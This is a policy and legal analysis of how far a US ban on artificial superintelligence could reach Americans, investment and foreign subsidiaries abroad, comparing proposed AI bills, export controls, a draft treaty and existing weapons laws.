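# How far a US ban on advanced AI could reach abroad: citizens, investment and foreign subsidiaries

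## Why a ban that stops at the border leaves gaps

A national ban on superintelligence would make it unlawful to build or deploy artificial intelligence that exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. The United States has no such law, though Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill for one in September 2026. Sanders and Casar write in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* that the bill would forbid any person or entity to develop or deploy a superintelligent system. Cappelletti (2026) reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* that it is unlikely to pass Congress. Once a superintelligence exists, the harm that a ban's supporters fear may already have happened, so a ban must cover the steps that lead to one: research on more capable models, large training runs, and the hiring and spending behind them.

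Those steps can happen in many countries, and Americans already do research, invest and own companies abroad. If Congress banned the work only on American soil, a researcher could take a job abroad, a fund could back a foreign lab, and a company could move the project to an overseas office. American courts presume that a federal statute applies only inside the United States unless Congress clearly says otherwise, so a ban that did not mention foreign conduct would probably leave much of this lawful.

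### An engineer, a fund and a subsidiary

Three invented cases make the problem concrete, and the AI industry of 2026 offers close counterparts to them.

The first gap is that an American engineer could move to London and join a British lab. At least one lab there is openly pursuing what a ban would forbid. David Silver, a former Google DeepMind researcher, founded Ineffable Intelligence in London. *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, by Huang and Lin, gives the lab's mission as "to make first contact with superintelligence". Huang and Lin wrote it for Sequoia Capital, an American venture firm that had just invested in the lab. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that six cofounders had joined the lab, including the former head of research at InstaDeep, another London AI company.

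The next case is a fund organised in Delaware that buys a stake in an AI lab in Abu Dhabi. Such investments can be large. Sequoia and Lightspeed, both American, led Ineffable's $1.1 billion seed round, as Muvija M reported for Reuters in April 2026, and Nvidia and Google also took part. The round was Europe's largest to that date. The British government invested too, which gives the host state (the foreign country where the work happens) its own stake in the lab. The Treasury's outbound investment rule already restricts some American investment in AI, but it targets China, so a lab in Abu Dhabi is a harder test for American law than one in Beijing would be.

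The last case, a London subsidiary of a California AI company, has many real counterparts. Google DeepMind, which grew out of a London company that Google bought in 2014, employs about 2,000 people in the United Kingdom, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*. OpenAI plans to make London its largest research hub outside the United States. Its chief research officer, Mark Chen, said that staff there would "own key components" of its frontier research, and ITPro's *‘A huge vote of confidence’* quoted him as saying that they already played a key role in the coding tool Codex and the model GPT-5.2. CDO Magazine's *Anthropic Expands London Presence with New Office for 800 Employees* (2026) reported that Anthropic had more than 200 London staff in April 2026 and plans for an office that could hold 800. Anthropic also has an office in Zurich that it calls "research-focused".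 In Dublin, OpenAI is adding 200 jobs and an applied AI lab, bringing its planned Irish hiring to 450, according to Stan (2026), in *OpenAI adds 200 Dublin jobs and builds its second applied AI lab*.

Headcounts overstate how much frontier research has moved abroad. City AM put OpenAI's London researchers at around 30 in February 2026. Two months later, RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027* put all London staff at about 200, including people in sales, policy and customer support. Researchers also need computing power, and OpenAI had just paused its main British data centre project. A purely domestic ban would immediately affect an overseas office that trains its models on American machines, but it would not reach one whose staff, funding and computers are all outside the US.

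### Making a law and enforcing it

A country needs two separate powers to govern conduct abroad. Jurisdiction to prescribe is its authority to apply its law to given people, property or conduct. Jurisdiction to enforce is its authority to compel obedience, for instance by arresting someone or seizing assets. American lawyers usually consult the American Law Institute's *The Foreign Relations Law of the United States* first on these questions. Its current version, the Restatement (Fourth), appeared in 2018. The institute is a private body of judges, scholars and practising lawyers. Its restatements do not bind courts, but courts often rely on them.

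A state may make law about conduct abroad when it has a "genuine connection" to the matter. Enforcement, however, "remains strictly territorial", according to *Jurisdiction to Adjudicate Under Customary International Law* (2018) by Dodge, Roberts and Stephan, who drafted the Restatement's sections on jurisdiction. The territorial rule goes back to the *Lotus* case of 1927, in which the Permanent Court of International Justice held that a state may not exercise its power on another state's territory unless custom or a treaty permits it.

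Enforcement covers more than arrests. The Restatement's notes on the subject, which the Argentine Republic (2025) reprinted in an American court filing, also list police and administrative investigations, taking witness statements and seizing property. An American agency would therefore need British consent to inspect a London lab's servers, just as it would to detain the lab's staff. Governments have sometimes acted without such consent. The notes cite the case of Humberto Alvarez-Machain, a Mexican doctor who was abducted from Mexico and brought to trial in the United States, and they class such abductions as violations of international law.

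A government can still do a good deal from its own territory. According to the same notes, a court may order someone to produce documents in another country, and may issue a warrant for a person overseas, as long as nobody tries to carry out either one on foreign soil. Argentina's filing also contains a trial judge's ruling that relies on *Koehler v. Bank of Bermuda* (2009), in which New York's highest court held that a court with authority over a defendant may order the defendant to hand over property outside the state. On that reasoning, a judge with authority over the Delaware fund could order it to give up its shares in the Abu Dhabi lab without sending anyone to Abu Dhabi.

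The engineer is harder to reach. If Congress extended a ban to Americans abroad, the engineer would be breaking American law from the day it took effect, but American agents could not make an arrest in London. They would have to ask Britain for extradition, which normally requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries (dual criminality). Unless Britain had a ban of its own, the request would probably fail. The practical threat would then be to the engineer's ties to the US, such as visits to family, a bank account or the hope of working in California again.

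Lawyers also distinguish jurisdiction to adjudicate, a court's authority to hear a case. Dodge and colleagues argue that customary international law hardly limits it, apart from immunities such as those of foreign states. They point to the American practice of letting a civil suit proceed because the plaintiff served papers on the defendant during a brief visit. Ryngaert (2021), in *The Restatement and the Law of Jurisdiction*, partly disagrees and thinks international law may set an outer limit. Either way, a court's power to hear a case does not include the power to make arrests abroad.

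### Which connections justify a law about conduct abroad

The Restatement recognises six kinds of genuine connection. The table paraphrases their definitions from *Extraterritoriality's Empire* (Criddle, 2024) and applies each to a superintelligence ban.

| Basis | What a state may regulate | Possible use in a ban |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Territory | People, property and conduct inside its borders | A training run in a Texas data centre |
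| Nationality | What its own nationals do abroad | The engineer in London; the Delaware fund |
| Effects | Conduct abroad with a substantial effect at home | A foreign lab whose system disrupts American networks |
| Passive personality | Conduct abroad that harms its nationals | A foreign system that injures Americans overseas |
| Protective principle | Foreigners' acts abroad against its security or a few other fundamental interests | A foreign lab that builds a system to attack the US government |
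| Universal jurisdiction | Offences of concern to every state, such as piracy, genocide and torture | None yet, since states have not agreed to treat building superintelligence as such an offence |

Nationality is the strongest basis for applying a ban abroad. Even Criddle, who wants much tighter limits on extraterritorial law (law that applies outside the country that made it), accepts it. Criddle argues that every people has a right to choose the laws that govern it, so one country wrongs another when it imposes rules there that the other's people never accepted. But Criddle holds that a state does not commit this wrong when it regulates its own expatriates, as long as they keep their full political rights at home. Americans abroad can vote in federal elections, so a law that still applied to the engineer in London would largely meet that condition.

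To use the effects principle against a foreigner working abroad, such as a British engineer who trains a dangerous model in a British lab with British money, the US government would have to persuade others that a grave risk counts as an effect. The rule, as H2O's *Chua Han Mow v. United States* reprints it from the Restatement, concerns conduct that "has a substantial effect". A superintelligence anywhere could affect the United States, but a ban is meant to stop the work before any such effect occurs.

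The protective principle does not obviously fit either. The Restatement's examples, which appear in H2O's *United States v. Campbell*, include espionage, counterfeiting a state's currency and conspiring to break its immigration laws, all acts against a particular state. A lab that hopes to cure diseases or make money is not acting against the United States, however dangerous its product might turn out to be.

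Applying US law on the basis of a weak link to American territory is also disputed. Much of the world's dollar trade passes through correspondent accounts, which foreign banks hold at American banks to move dollars. Ryngaert asks whether using such an account is a "genuine territorial connection", and complains that the Restatement leaves the phrase largely undefined. The answer would matter if the Abu Dhabi lab took no American investment but paid its suppliers in dollars.

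Congress could still write a broader law. Ryngaert notes that American courts try to read statutes in line with international law, but follow the statute when its text can't be read that way. Congress could therefore outlaw every superintelligence project on earth, and American judges might have to apply that law. But other governments would have no obligation to follow it, and the United States would need their help to enforce it.

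### US persons, branches and subsidiaries

American statutes seldom rely on nationality alone. Many use the term "US person", whose definition varies from law to law but usually covers US citizens and permanent residents anywhere, companies organised under US law and their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. A French citizen with American permanent residence who works in London is a US person under most definitions but not a US national, so the nationality principle gives weaker support for applying US law to that person.

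Whether a ban reaches a company's foreign office often depends on whether the office is a branch or a subsidiary. A branch is legally part of the company, so a ban that binds a California company also binds its London branch. A subsidiary is a separate company under the host state's law, with its own directors and its own duties there. It is normally not a US person, even if it does the same work as a branch and its California parent owns every share.

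Congress can reach a foreign subsidiary in two ways. It can order the American parent to keep the subsidiary out of the forbidden work, relying on the parent's nationality and its control as owner. Or it can regulate the subsidiary directly, treating American ownership as a sufficient connection to the United States. A host state is more likely to resent the second approach because it regards the subsidiary as one of its own companies. A rule for US persons would also cover individual Americans on the subsidiary's staff, but not their British colleagues.

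### Powers that presidents already have

Two existing statutes would matter whether or not Congress passed a ban. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 lets a president declare a national emergency over an unusual and extraordinary threat that comes wholly or largely from abroad. The president may then freeze property, or restrict or forbid transactions, in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest, as long as the person or property is subject to US jurisdiction. The Delaware fund's purchase of shares from an Abu Dhabi company is the kind of transaction the act is aimed at.

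The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises controls on the export of goods, software and technology, and on their later transfer between or within foreign countries. It also lets the government restrict US persons anywhere in the world from supporting certain activities, including work on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and work for foreign military or intelligence services. The Commerce Department applies these powers through the Export Administration Regulations. The act does not name superintelligence among those activities, so using it against the engineer in London would require a new provision or a link between the engineer's work and an activity the act already covers.

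### What different evidence can settle

How far a ban could reach depends partly on law and partly on behaviour. Bills and existing statutes show what authority Congress has been willing to claim over Americans, their money and their companies abroad, and a ban could copy them, but they do not show whether anyone obeyed. Court rulings settle which of those claims American judges will uphold, though a British or Emirati court need not agree. Enforcement cases are better evidence of practical power because they record actual fines, arrests and settlements, but they leave out the people whom investigators never found or could not reach.

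Disputes with other governments show where host states have pushed back and whether the US gave way. Studies of migration, hiring and investment come closest to showing whether people and money stopped or went elsewhere after a control took effect. But these studies cover narrower controls, and nobody has yet observed how researchers and investors respond to a ban on superintelligence.

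## What AI bills and draft agreements say about conduct abroad

People who want to stop or slow advanced AI have proposed four ways to deal with work on it abroad. The Sanders-Casar bill would ban superintelligence in the United States and direct the government to seek agreements with other countries. A bill by Senator Josh Hawley would apply to Americans and their companies in China. An earlier Sanders bill would cut off the supply of chips to countries without similar laws. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a California non-profit that wants to halt work on superintelligence, has drafted a treaty under which each government would enforce the rules in its own territory.

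Congress has passed none of the three bills and no government has signed the draft treaty, so no court has interpreted their wording and no agency has tried to enforce it. The texts are good evidence of what their sponsors wanted but weak evidence of what Congress would accept, because a single senator can introduce a bill.

### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026 and unveiled it on 23 September, and the definition of superintelligence changed in between. Their first summary included any system that can match human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Stan (2026), in *Sanders bill would ban superintelligence and create a Department of AI*, reports that the later text is narrower. It covers a system that beats human performance in most domains or tasks, or one that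 could devise and carry out a way to wipe out humanity or strip people of power.

Development of less capable systems would pause immediately, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had its staff and rules in place. Stan gives the threshold as 10^25 FLOP (the arithmetic operations used to train a model). After the pause, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) adds that companies would have to submit plans before development and get approval before public release. Wilkins's *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models* (2026) reports that the bill, now H.R. 10538, would also require labs to give the department complete access to their digital and physical infrastructure.

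Individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be forcibly dissolved, which the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Wilkins also reports that individual employees could be banned from working in the industry for ten years. The sponsors compare the prison term to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Some weapons statutes expressly cover Americans abroad, but the sponsors' summary lists no such rule for superintelligence.

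Neither that summary nor the sponsors' press release mentions Americans who work abroad, American investment in foreign labs or the foreign subsidiaries of American companies. The ban would apply to any "person or entity", which could in principle mean anyone on earth, but courts don't usually treat such general words as enough to overcome the presumption against extraterritoriality. Unless the bill's operative clauses are more explicit than the summary, a judge would probably limit the ban to conduct inside the United States.

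Some of the provisions could still affect work abroad. The penalties cover attempts to "circumvent" the ban as well as to violate it. If executives in California sent a half-trained model to their London office to be finished there, prosecutors could argue that the circumvention happened in California. That argument would not work against an engineer who resigned and took a job in London.

The charter might reach further, because a company would need one to keep selling advanced AI to Americans. The department could perhaps refuse a charter to a company whose London subsidiary was building a superintelligence. The same condition could influence a British-owned lab that wanted American customers. No published account of the bill describes such a condition, so Congress or the department would have to add it.

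Forced dissolution would be less useful abroad. The London subsidiary exists under British law, so an American court could not dissolve it. The court could dissolve the California parent, but a liquidator would have to sell or distribute the parent's shares in the subsidiary, possibly to a foreign buyer that would continue the work. The ten-year employment ban could backfire by giving engineers barred from the American industry a strong reason to look for jobs overseas.

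The bill's only explicitly international provision concerns foreign policy. According to a press release from Sen. Bernie Sanders' office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the United States would pursue international agreements, coordination with allies and "policies such as export controls" to prevent superintelligence anywhere in the world. Roll Call reports that the new department would have to work with the State Department on the agreements. Because this provision only instructs officials, it would not make the engineer's job in London a crime.

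Sanders and Casar may get a chance to add something stronger on conduct abroad. If their bill has not passed when the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse, and they would have to reintroduce it. After the November midterm elections, Wilkins reported that the bill was gaining momentum as Democrats prepared to take control of Congress, although moderate Democrats had not yet committed to it.

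### Hawley's bill on Americans and China

Hawley's bill, S. 321, comes closest to a ban that applies to people wherever they are. The U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025) would add a chapter to the federal criminal code that forbids US persons to do AI research or development in China, or anywhere if the work is for, or in collaboration with, a Chinese "entity of concern". That term covers universities, laboratories and companies organised under Chinese law, the Chinese government, and any company with its headquarters or main stock listing in China. Hong Kong and Macau count as part of China.

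Hawley's bill bases its definition of a US person on a 1992 law on trade with Cuba, which covers citizens, permanent residents and organisations formed under American law. The bill adds American universities and research institutions, and certain protected individuals "wherever located or employed". The drafting is untidy because the bill joins "protected individual" and "permanent resident" with "and". Read literally, this means a person must be both, so a refugee who is not yet a permanent resident would fall outside the clause.

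The last part of the definition matters most for subsidiaries because it covers any person or corporation that another US person controls. Hawley's bill takes its meaning of control from the regulations that the government uses to screen foreign purchases of American companies. Under those rules, an owner can control a company without holding a majority of its shares, as long as it can decide important matters. The clause also applies down a chain of companies, so if a California company controls a London company that controls a Zurich one, all three are US persons.

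S. 321 therefore takes the second approach to subsidiaries described earlier, in which Congress regulates the foreign company directly. The London company would itself break American law if it did the forbidden research. The bill also sets fines for any "officer, director, partner, agent, or employee" who violates the research ban, but the ban applies only to US persons. A British employee of the company would probably be liable only if a court read the employee clause as widening the ban.

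The penalties for research are financial:

- A company could be fined up to $100 million and an individual up to $1 million.
- Both would forfeit any federal licence, contract, grant or public benefit, and would be ineligible for federal financial assistance for five years.
- The government could also sue for three times its damages, in any district where the defendant lives, "is found" or has an agent.

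Such a suit might not reach an engineer who had settled in London until they next visited the US, and someone with no federal contracts or benefits would have little to forfeit. A permanent resident would risk more than a citizen, because the bill adds the offence to immigration law's list of aggravated felonies, for which the government can deport non-citizens.

The research ban carries no prison term, although Hawley put it in the criminal code. The bill's separate bans on trade and investment carry up to 20 years in prison because they use the penalties in the export control and emergency powers statutes. An American would face a fine for doing AI research in a Beijing laboratory but could go to prison for wilfully exporting AI technology to it.

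The investment ban would take effect a year after enactment. It would forbid US persons to knowingly hold or manage an interest in certain Chinese AI companies, or to lend to them. It would cover only those that assist China's military, help develop surveillance, or are implicated in human rights abuses. An "interest" includes indirect holdings and derivatives that copy the returns on a company's shares. Because the bill bans holding an interest, investors would have to sell stakes they already own, whereas the Treasury's existing outbound investment rule mainly covers new transactions.

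None of this would apply to the three cases in London and Abu Dhabi unless a Chinese entity were involved. The table shows how the bill would apply to them if Congress replaced "China" with "any foreign country" throughout.

| Subject | S. 321 as drafted | If it covered every foreign country |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Research | No AI research in China, or elsewhere for or with Chinese entities | The engineer could not join the London lab |
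| Research information | No transfers to, from or within China | Emailing results to a colleague in Paris could be an offence |
| Investment | No interests in, or loans to, certain Chinese AI companies | The Delaware fund would have to sell its Abu Dhabi stake if the lab met the military, surveillance or human rights test |
| Controlled companies | Count as US persons | The London subsidiary would have to stop its own research |
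| Exports | No AI technology to China | No AI technology to anywhere |

Hawley's bill, S. 321, names conduct in China, so a court could hardly doubt that Congress meant the law to apply abroad. That explicit wording is the part of the bill most worth copying. A wider ban would be just as explicit if it named conduct in "any foreign country."

But swapping the words alone would make the law far too broad. The bill defines AI to include any software or process that uses computation to "make or aid decisions", which would cover a good deal of ordinary software and bar an American from writing a scheduling program in Paris. To turn the bill into a ban on superintelligence, Congress would need a much narrower definition, such as a capability test or a FLOP threshold. It would also have to drop the military and surveillance conditions on investment, since a lab could build a dangerous system without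 meeting any of them. Congress would need a separate domestic ban as well, because S. 321 does not restrict most AI research inside the United States.

Even a well-drafted version would not cover a British engineer at a British lab funded with British money. This wider version would also be far more contentious than Hawley's bill, which is aimed at a rival, because it would restrict research by American-controlled companies in Britain, France and Japan.

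### Chips as a way to reach foreign labs

A control on hardware can reach some of the people that a rule for US persons misses. In March 2026, Senator Sanders introduced S. 4214, the *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act*. The bill is mostly domestic and would stop the construction and upgrading of AI data centres in the United States until Congress passes a set of new laws. Section 4 would also require the Commerce Department to block chips, computers and networking equipment from going to any country without comparable laws if they are meant for AI data centres or for training or running AI models at scale.

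The buyer's nationality would not matter. Even if Britain had no comparable law, neither a British lab nor an American company's London subsidiary could buy the chips. Enforcement would also be easier than in the engineer's case, because the government would mostly deal with sellers. Nvidia, the main seller of AI chips, is an American company that American officials can inspect, fine and prosecute at home.

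Many AI chips never enter the United States, however. A factory in Taiwan may make a chip and ship it straight to Abu Dhabi. Under the foreign direct product rule, US export controls apply to some foreign-made goods because of the technology behind them. The rule can cover a chip that is the direct product of specified American technology or software, such as a chip-design program. It can also cover a chip made in a plant if the plant, or a major component of it, is itself a direct product of such technology. The rule usually adds conditions about the type of product, its destination or its buyer.

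Suppose a Taiwanese company designs a chip, makes it on American equipment and sells it to the Abu Dhabi lab. If the sale meets the rule's conditions, the company needs an American licence, even though neither the seller nor the buyer is American. It has a strong reason to comply, because the United States could otherwise cut off the tools and software its factory needs. The Commerce Department used the rule in 2020 to restrict chip supplies to Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, and extended it to advanced computing chips for China in 2022.

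S. 4214 does not mention the foreign direct product rule. Section 4 applies to exports, "reexports" (shipments from one foreign country to another) and "in-country transfers" (changes of user or use within a foreign country). It takes these terms from the Export Control Reform Act, which defines them for goods already under American control. To cover chips made abroad, the Commerce Department would probably have to write a new version of the rule for AI data centres in every country without comparable laws.

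That could be almost every country. Section 4's standard goes well beyond safety. It requires laws that provide for government approval of AI products, protect workers from losing their jobs to AI, keep data centres from raising electricity bills, let local communities reject data centres, and ensure that data centres create union jobs. The United States does not have these laws, which is why the bill proposes a moratorium. If the Commerce Department applied the standard strictly, the bill would at first impose a nearly worldwide embargo on chips for AI.

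The standard is also poorly suited to a superintelligence ban. A country that outlawed superintelligence entirely could still fail it for having no rule on union labour. A country could also pass every test without banning superintelligence by name, although its regulators would have to consider the "future of humanity" before approving a product. A drafter who wanted to use chip sales to support a ban could fix this by making a comparable ban in the buyer's country the only condition of sale, which would give foreign governments a reason to pass one.

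The hardware restrictions also have gaps. Section 4 restricts the movement of equipment, so a lab that already owned enough chips could keep using them. A foreign lab might rent computing power in an existing American data centre, because renting a machine does not export it and the moratorium would stop only construction and upgrades. The restrictions are weakest against a country that can make its own AI chips without American technology, as China is trying to do.

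### The treaty route

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement, published in November 2025, centres on a coalition led by the United States and China. Members would limit how much computing anyone could use to train a model, prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence, and track AI chips so that other members could check compliance. Each state would apply these rules within its own jurisdiction.

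If Britain and the United Arab Emirates joined, most of the problems in the three cases would disappear. British police could arrest the engineer in London under British law. British inspectors could enter the subsidiary's offices, and the Emirati government could shut the Abu Dhabi lab whoever owned it. Extradition would be easier if the engineer fled to another member country, because the work would be a crime in both countries.

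An American could move to a country that refused to join a treaty and lawfully continue the work there, unless US law also applied to Americans abroad. Congress could therefore supplement the treaty with a law that forbids US persons to do the work abroad, but only in countries without a comparable ban. S. 4214 places the same condition on chips. Under such a law, the US restrictions would no longer apply in Britain once Britain had a comparable ban.

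The institute estimates that a pause by the United States alone might gain only about six months. That is a notable concession from an institute that favours a halt, but it is still a forecast. The delay could be longer if the pause also kept American engineers, money and chips out of foreign projects, and shorter if the work moved abroad.

### Whether to act at home first

The sponsors of the ban think the United States should not wait for other countries. In their press release, they cite promises by Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to halt or pause development if their systems outpaced their safeguards, and complain that none of the three has taken meaningful steps to keep them. Some people at the labs agree that legislation is needed. Swante Scholz, a software engineer at Google DeepMind who was speaking personally, told the Associated Press that a ban "would be a positive change for the foreseeable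 future" (Cappelletti).

Casar acknowledged at the September unveiling that some critics, including people in the tech industry, oppose a mandatory domestic pause without an international agreement. Roll Call quotes the reply that leaving companies to make voluntary commitments based on their own tolerance for risk "is not how this works in any other industry". The findings in S. 4214 cite two heads of leading labs who set a similar condition. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said in 2026 that he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies would pause too, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he would favour trying to slow down if other countries did the same. Sanders included these conditional statements in the bill as support for a pause.

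Some people who take the danger seriously want a treaty first. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, praised the sponsors for confronting superintelligence but called for "a more measured approach". He had earlier urged Trump and Xi Jinping to reach an enforceable and verifiable deal. Barrett (2026) reported in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* that tech chief executives were also urging the United Nations to act.

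The two camps partly agree, since the Sanders-Casar bill would order the government to seek agreements as well as imposing a ban, and Sanders has urged Trump to work with Xi on one. They differ over whether the US should impose a ban before an agreement is reached. Acting first would stop the American work sooner and give American negotiators a domestic law to point to. Waiting would avoid the risk of giving up an American lead without getting an agreement. But waiting also depends on a president who wants a deal, and Trump, who could also veto a domestic ban, told the UN General Assembly in September that he opposed a "globalist scheme to control" AI and that "whoever wins superintelligence wins".

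A third group rejects the ban outright. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, issued a statement opposing it on the day the sponsors announced it (ITIF 2026). The foundation's president, Daniel Castro, argued that China would keep developing advanced AI even if the United States stopped, so a ban would give China a strategic advantage without removing the underlying risks. Castro also thinks that many of the worst risks are speculative, while the benefits to medicine, science and productivity are already real. He would rather continue safety research alongside the development of more capable systems.

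The objection about China is strong but not conclusive. The institute's own six-month estimate implies that a pause by the US alone would not hold others back for long. Supporters of a ban can reply that even a short delay could be worthwhile if it gave governments time to negotiate, and that a country gains nothing by being first to build a system it cannot control. The second reply depends on how likely a loss of control is, and Castro and the sponsors disagree most about that.

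Applying the ban to Americans abroad would answer only part of Castro's objection. That could keep American engineers, investors and subsidiaries from helping a rival catch up, and chip controls could slow the rival further. But none of these bills would cover a Chinese lab with Chinese staff, money and chips, and stopping it would require a decision by the Chinese government.

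## Laws that follow American citizens wherever they work

An American who helps make a chemical weapon in another country commits a federal crime, and an American who helps a foreign company enrich uranium needs the Energy Department's permission. Hawley's S. 321 would extend this long-standing practice of restricting Americans' work abroad to AI research. Congress has written two kinds of law about technical work abroad: outright bans with long prison terms, and permit systems that allow the work if an agency approves it or has already cleared the country concerned.

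None of these laws would stop the American engineer in London from doing ordinary research on more capable AI. But Congress could reuse much of their wording in a superintelligence ban, though some of it would fit far better than the rest.

### Crimes that Americans can commit anywhere

The atomic weapons ban dates from 1954. The current version, in the U.S. Code, forbids "any person, inside or outside of the United States" from knowingly taking part in developing an atomic weapon, or making, possessing or using one. A separate clause lists the situations in which the United States has jurisdiction, including when an offence outside the country is "committed by a national of the United States".

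Congress added both pieces of wording only in 2004. For fifty years before that, the ban applied to "any person" without stating whether that included people abroad. The published summary of the Sanders-Casar bill has the same gap. A 2023 amendment moved the jurisdiction clause and created a minor offence of obstructing nuclear couriers, but did not change the rule for Americans abroad.

The U.S. ban on biological weapons extends to Americans abroad through a single sentence. The U.S. Code's *Biological Weapons* (2017) provides for extraterritorial jurisdiction over an offence "committed by or against a national of the United States", and the U.S. Code's *Prohibitions with respect to biological weapons* still had that sentence in January 2026. The maximum penalty is life in prison. An American who knowingly helps a foreign state or organisation to develop such a weapon is also guilty, even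 without handling a biological agent.

The *Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998* added a chapter to the U.S. Code, *Chemical Weapons*, which applies to conduct that "takes place outside of the United States and is committed by a national". The chapter also forbids assisting anyone "in any way" to break the ban. A court can imprison an offender for any term of years, and can impose life imprisonment or death if someone dies as a result.

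The chemical weapons law also has milder penalties, which may be more practical against someone overseas. The Attorney General can sue for up to $100,000 per violation and needs to show only that the violation probably happened. The president can also bar an offender from exporting goods or technology from the United States, and this provision expressly covers Americans abroad.

All three laws use the word "national", which in US law means citizens and a small number of other people who owe the country permanent allegiance, mostly from American Samoa. That part of each clause would not cover the French permanent resident mentioned earlier, or a former American who had renounced citizenship before starting the work.

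The atomic clause also gives the United States jurisdiction over an offender who aids, or conspires with, anyone already under US jurisdiction, which could include some foreigners. Read literally, it would cover a British physicist who plotted with an American colleague to build a bomb. The chemical weapons clause has no such provision. If Congress put one in a superintelligence ban, a single American on a London research team could expose the whole team to prosecution. Britain would surely object, and the nationality principle would not justify US jurisdiction over the team's non-American members.

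### Purpose, and the smallpox model

The biological weapons law would be a poor model for the offence itself, because it depends on the developer's purpose. It forbids developing an agent "for use as a weapon" but allows protective work, genuine research and other peaceful purposes. Congress recorded that it did not intend to restrict peaceful science. Nearly every AI lab could claim a peaceful purpose, most of them truthfully, but people who want a ban fear the system itself, whatever its makers intend.

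Congress took a stricter approach to variola, the virus that causes smallpox, in 2004. Under the U.S. Code, nobody may knowingly produce, engineer, synthesise or possess it without the health secretary's authority, even to develop a vaccine. The minimum sentence is 25 years, and the jurisdiction clause closely follows the one for atomic weapons. Congress wrote in its findings that a private individual or company has "no legitimate reason" to make the virus without explicit government authorisation. Supporters of a superintelligence ban make nearly the same argument about private AI labs.

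The smallpox law also has a measurable test, covering the virus and any derivative that contains more than 85 percent of its gene sequence. An AI statute could similarly use a FLOP threshold, which would make it easier to prove that someone acted "knowingly", a word that appears in all these bans. Prosecutors would struggle to prove that an engineer knew the next model would be superintelligent, because the engineer might sincerely believe it would fall short. They could more easily prove that the engineer knew how large the training run was.

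The comparison with smallpox has limits because no industry was trying to sell smallpox when Congress acted, and scientists agree on what it is, whereas there is no agreed test for superintelligence. A compute threshold is only a rough substitute for such a test because better methods can produce a more capable model from the same amount of computing.

If Congress combined the smallpox offence with the nationality clause, the engineer would commit a crime by doing the forbidden work in London, but arresting the engineer would still require British help. The Congressional Research Service (2012), which advises Congress, warned that there are many obstacles to enforcing extraterritorial criminal laws. For example, American investigators must respect an American suspect's constitutional rights when they conduct a search or interrogation jointly with foreign police. The wording of a statute also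 doesn't show whether Americans abroad obey it.

### A treaty that requires nationality rules

The Chemical Weapons Convention requires its members to pass this kind of law. Under Article VII(1), each member state must prohibit people on its territory from doing what the convention forbids states to do. It must also extend those criminal laws to its own nationals anywhere, in conformity with international law. Congress met this requirement in 1998 when it covered Americans abroad.

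Most members report that they have done the same. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which oversees the treaty, counts 132 of 193 members with full rules on nationals abroad and nine with partial rules in its *Overview of the Status of Implementation of Article VII* (2025). In 2013, 122 members had full rules. These figures are based on governments' own reports and cover laws, not investigations or convictions.

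That leaves 52 members that have not reported even a partial rule on nationals abroad. Among them, Bahrain, Ecuador and Honduras had every other measure listed in OPCW's *Status of Implementation of Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2024). A treaty can oblige governments to pass such a law, but some will be slow to do it. The duty is also loose about punishment, since an older OPCW paper accepts administrative penalties as well as criminal ones.

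Even so, the convention is strong evidence that governments accept nationality rules for dangerous technical work. It also removes the dual criminality obstacle. If the engineer were making nerve gas in London, that would be a crime in Britain too, so Britain could prosecute or extradite them.

If the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement had a clause like Article VII(1), each member would also be responsible for its own nationals in non-member countries. The United States would then be meeting a shared obligation by applying its ban abroad, so other members could hardly call that an intrusion.

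### Permission to help foreign nuclear programmes

Section 57b of the US *Atomic Energy Act of 1954* forbids taking part, directly or indirectly, in producing special nuclear material (mainly plutonium and enriched uranium) outside the United States without authorisation. A person can get authorisation through a nuclear cooperation agreement between governments or from the Secretary of Energy, who must first find that the work will not harm American interests.

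The Energy Department runs the system through a regulation known as Part 810. Americans may do most civilian nuclear work without an individual permit in countries on the department's list of generally authorised destinations. Britain is on the list, so an American could take a job at an ordinary power reactor there. Work in a country that is not on the list needs specific approval.

Americans need specific approval to work on some technologies, wherever the work takes place. These include uranium enrichment and the reprocessing of spent fuel, which can both yield material for a bomb. An American who wanted to design enrichment equipment in Britain would need this approval, even though Britain is a close ally and already has nuclear weapons.

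Under the U.S. Code, a wilful violation of section 57b carries up to ten years in prison, or up to life if the offender intended to injure the United States or to secure an advantage for a foreign nation.

This design would work well for AI. Congress could let the engineer build medical software or a modest language model in London, but require specific approval for a very large training run in any country. An agency would refuse approval for anything meant to produce a superintelligence. Unlike a flat ban, this would let the engineer find out in advance whether a project was lawful. It would also give officials a record of who was doing advanced work and where, at least for those who applied.

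However, an agency can weaken a permit system without a vote in Congress. The Energy Department decides which countries go on the general list, and an AI agency with the same power could add a friendly country that had no ban of its own. A statute could prevent that by specifying which activities the agency may never authorise.

### Permission to help foreign militaries

The arms export rules come closer to regulating people's skills. The U.S. Code's *Control of arms exports and imports* authorises the president to control exports of "defense articles and defense services" and to decide which items count. The State Department lists those items on the US Munitions List. Under its regulations, an American performs a defense service by helping a foreign person design, develop, make, repair or use a listed item, whether the help takes place in the United States or abroad.

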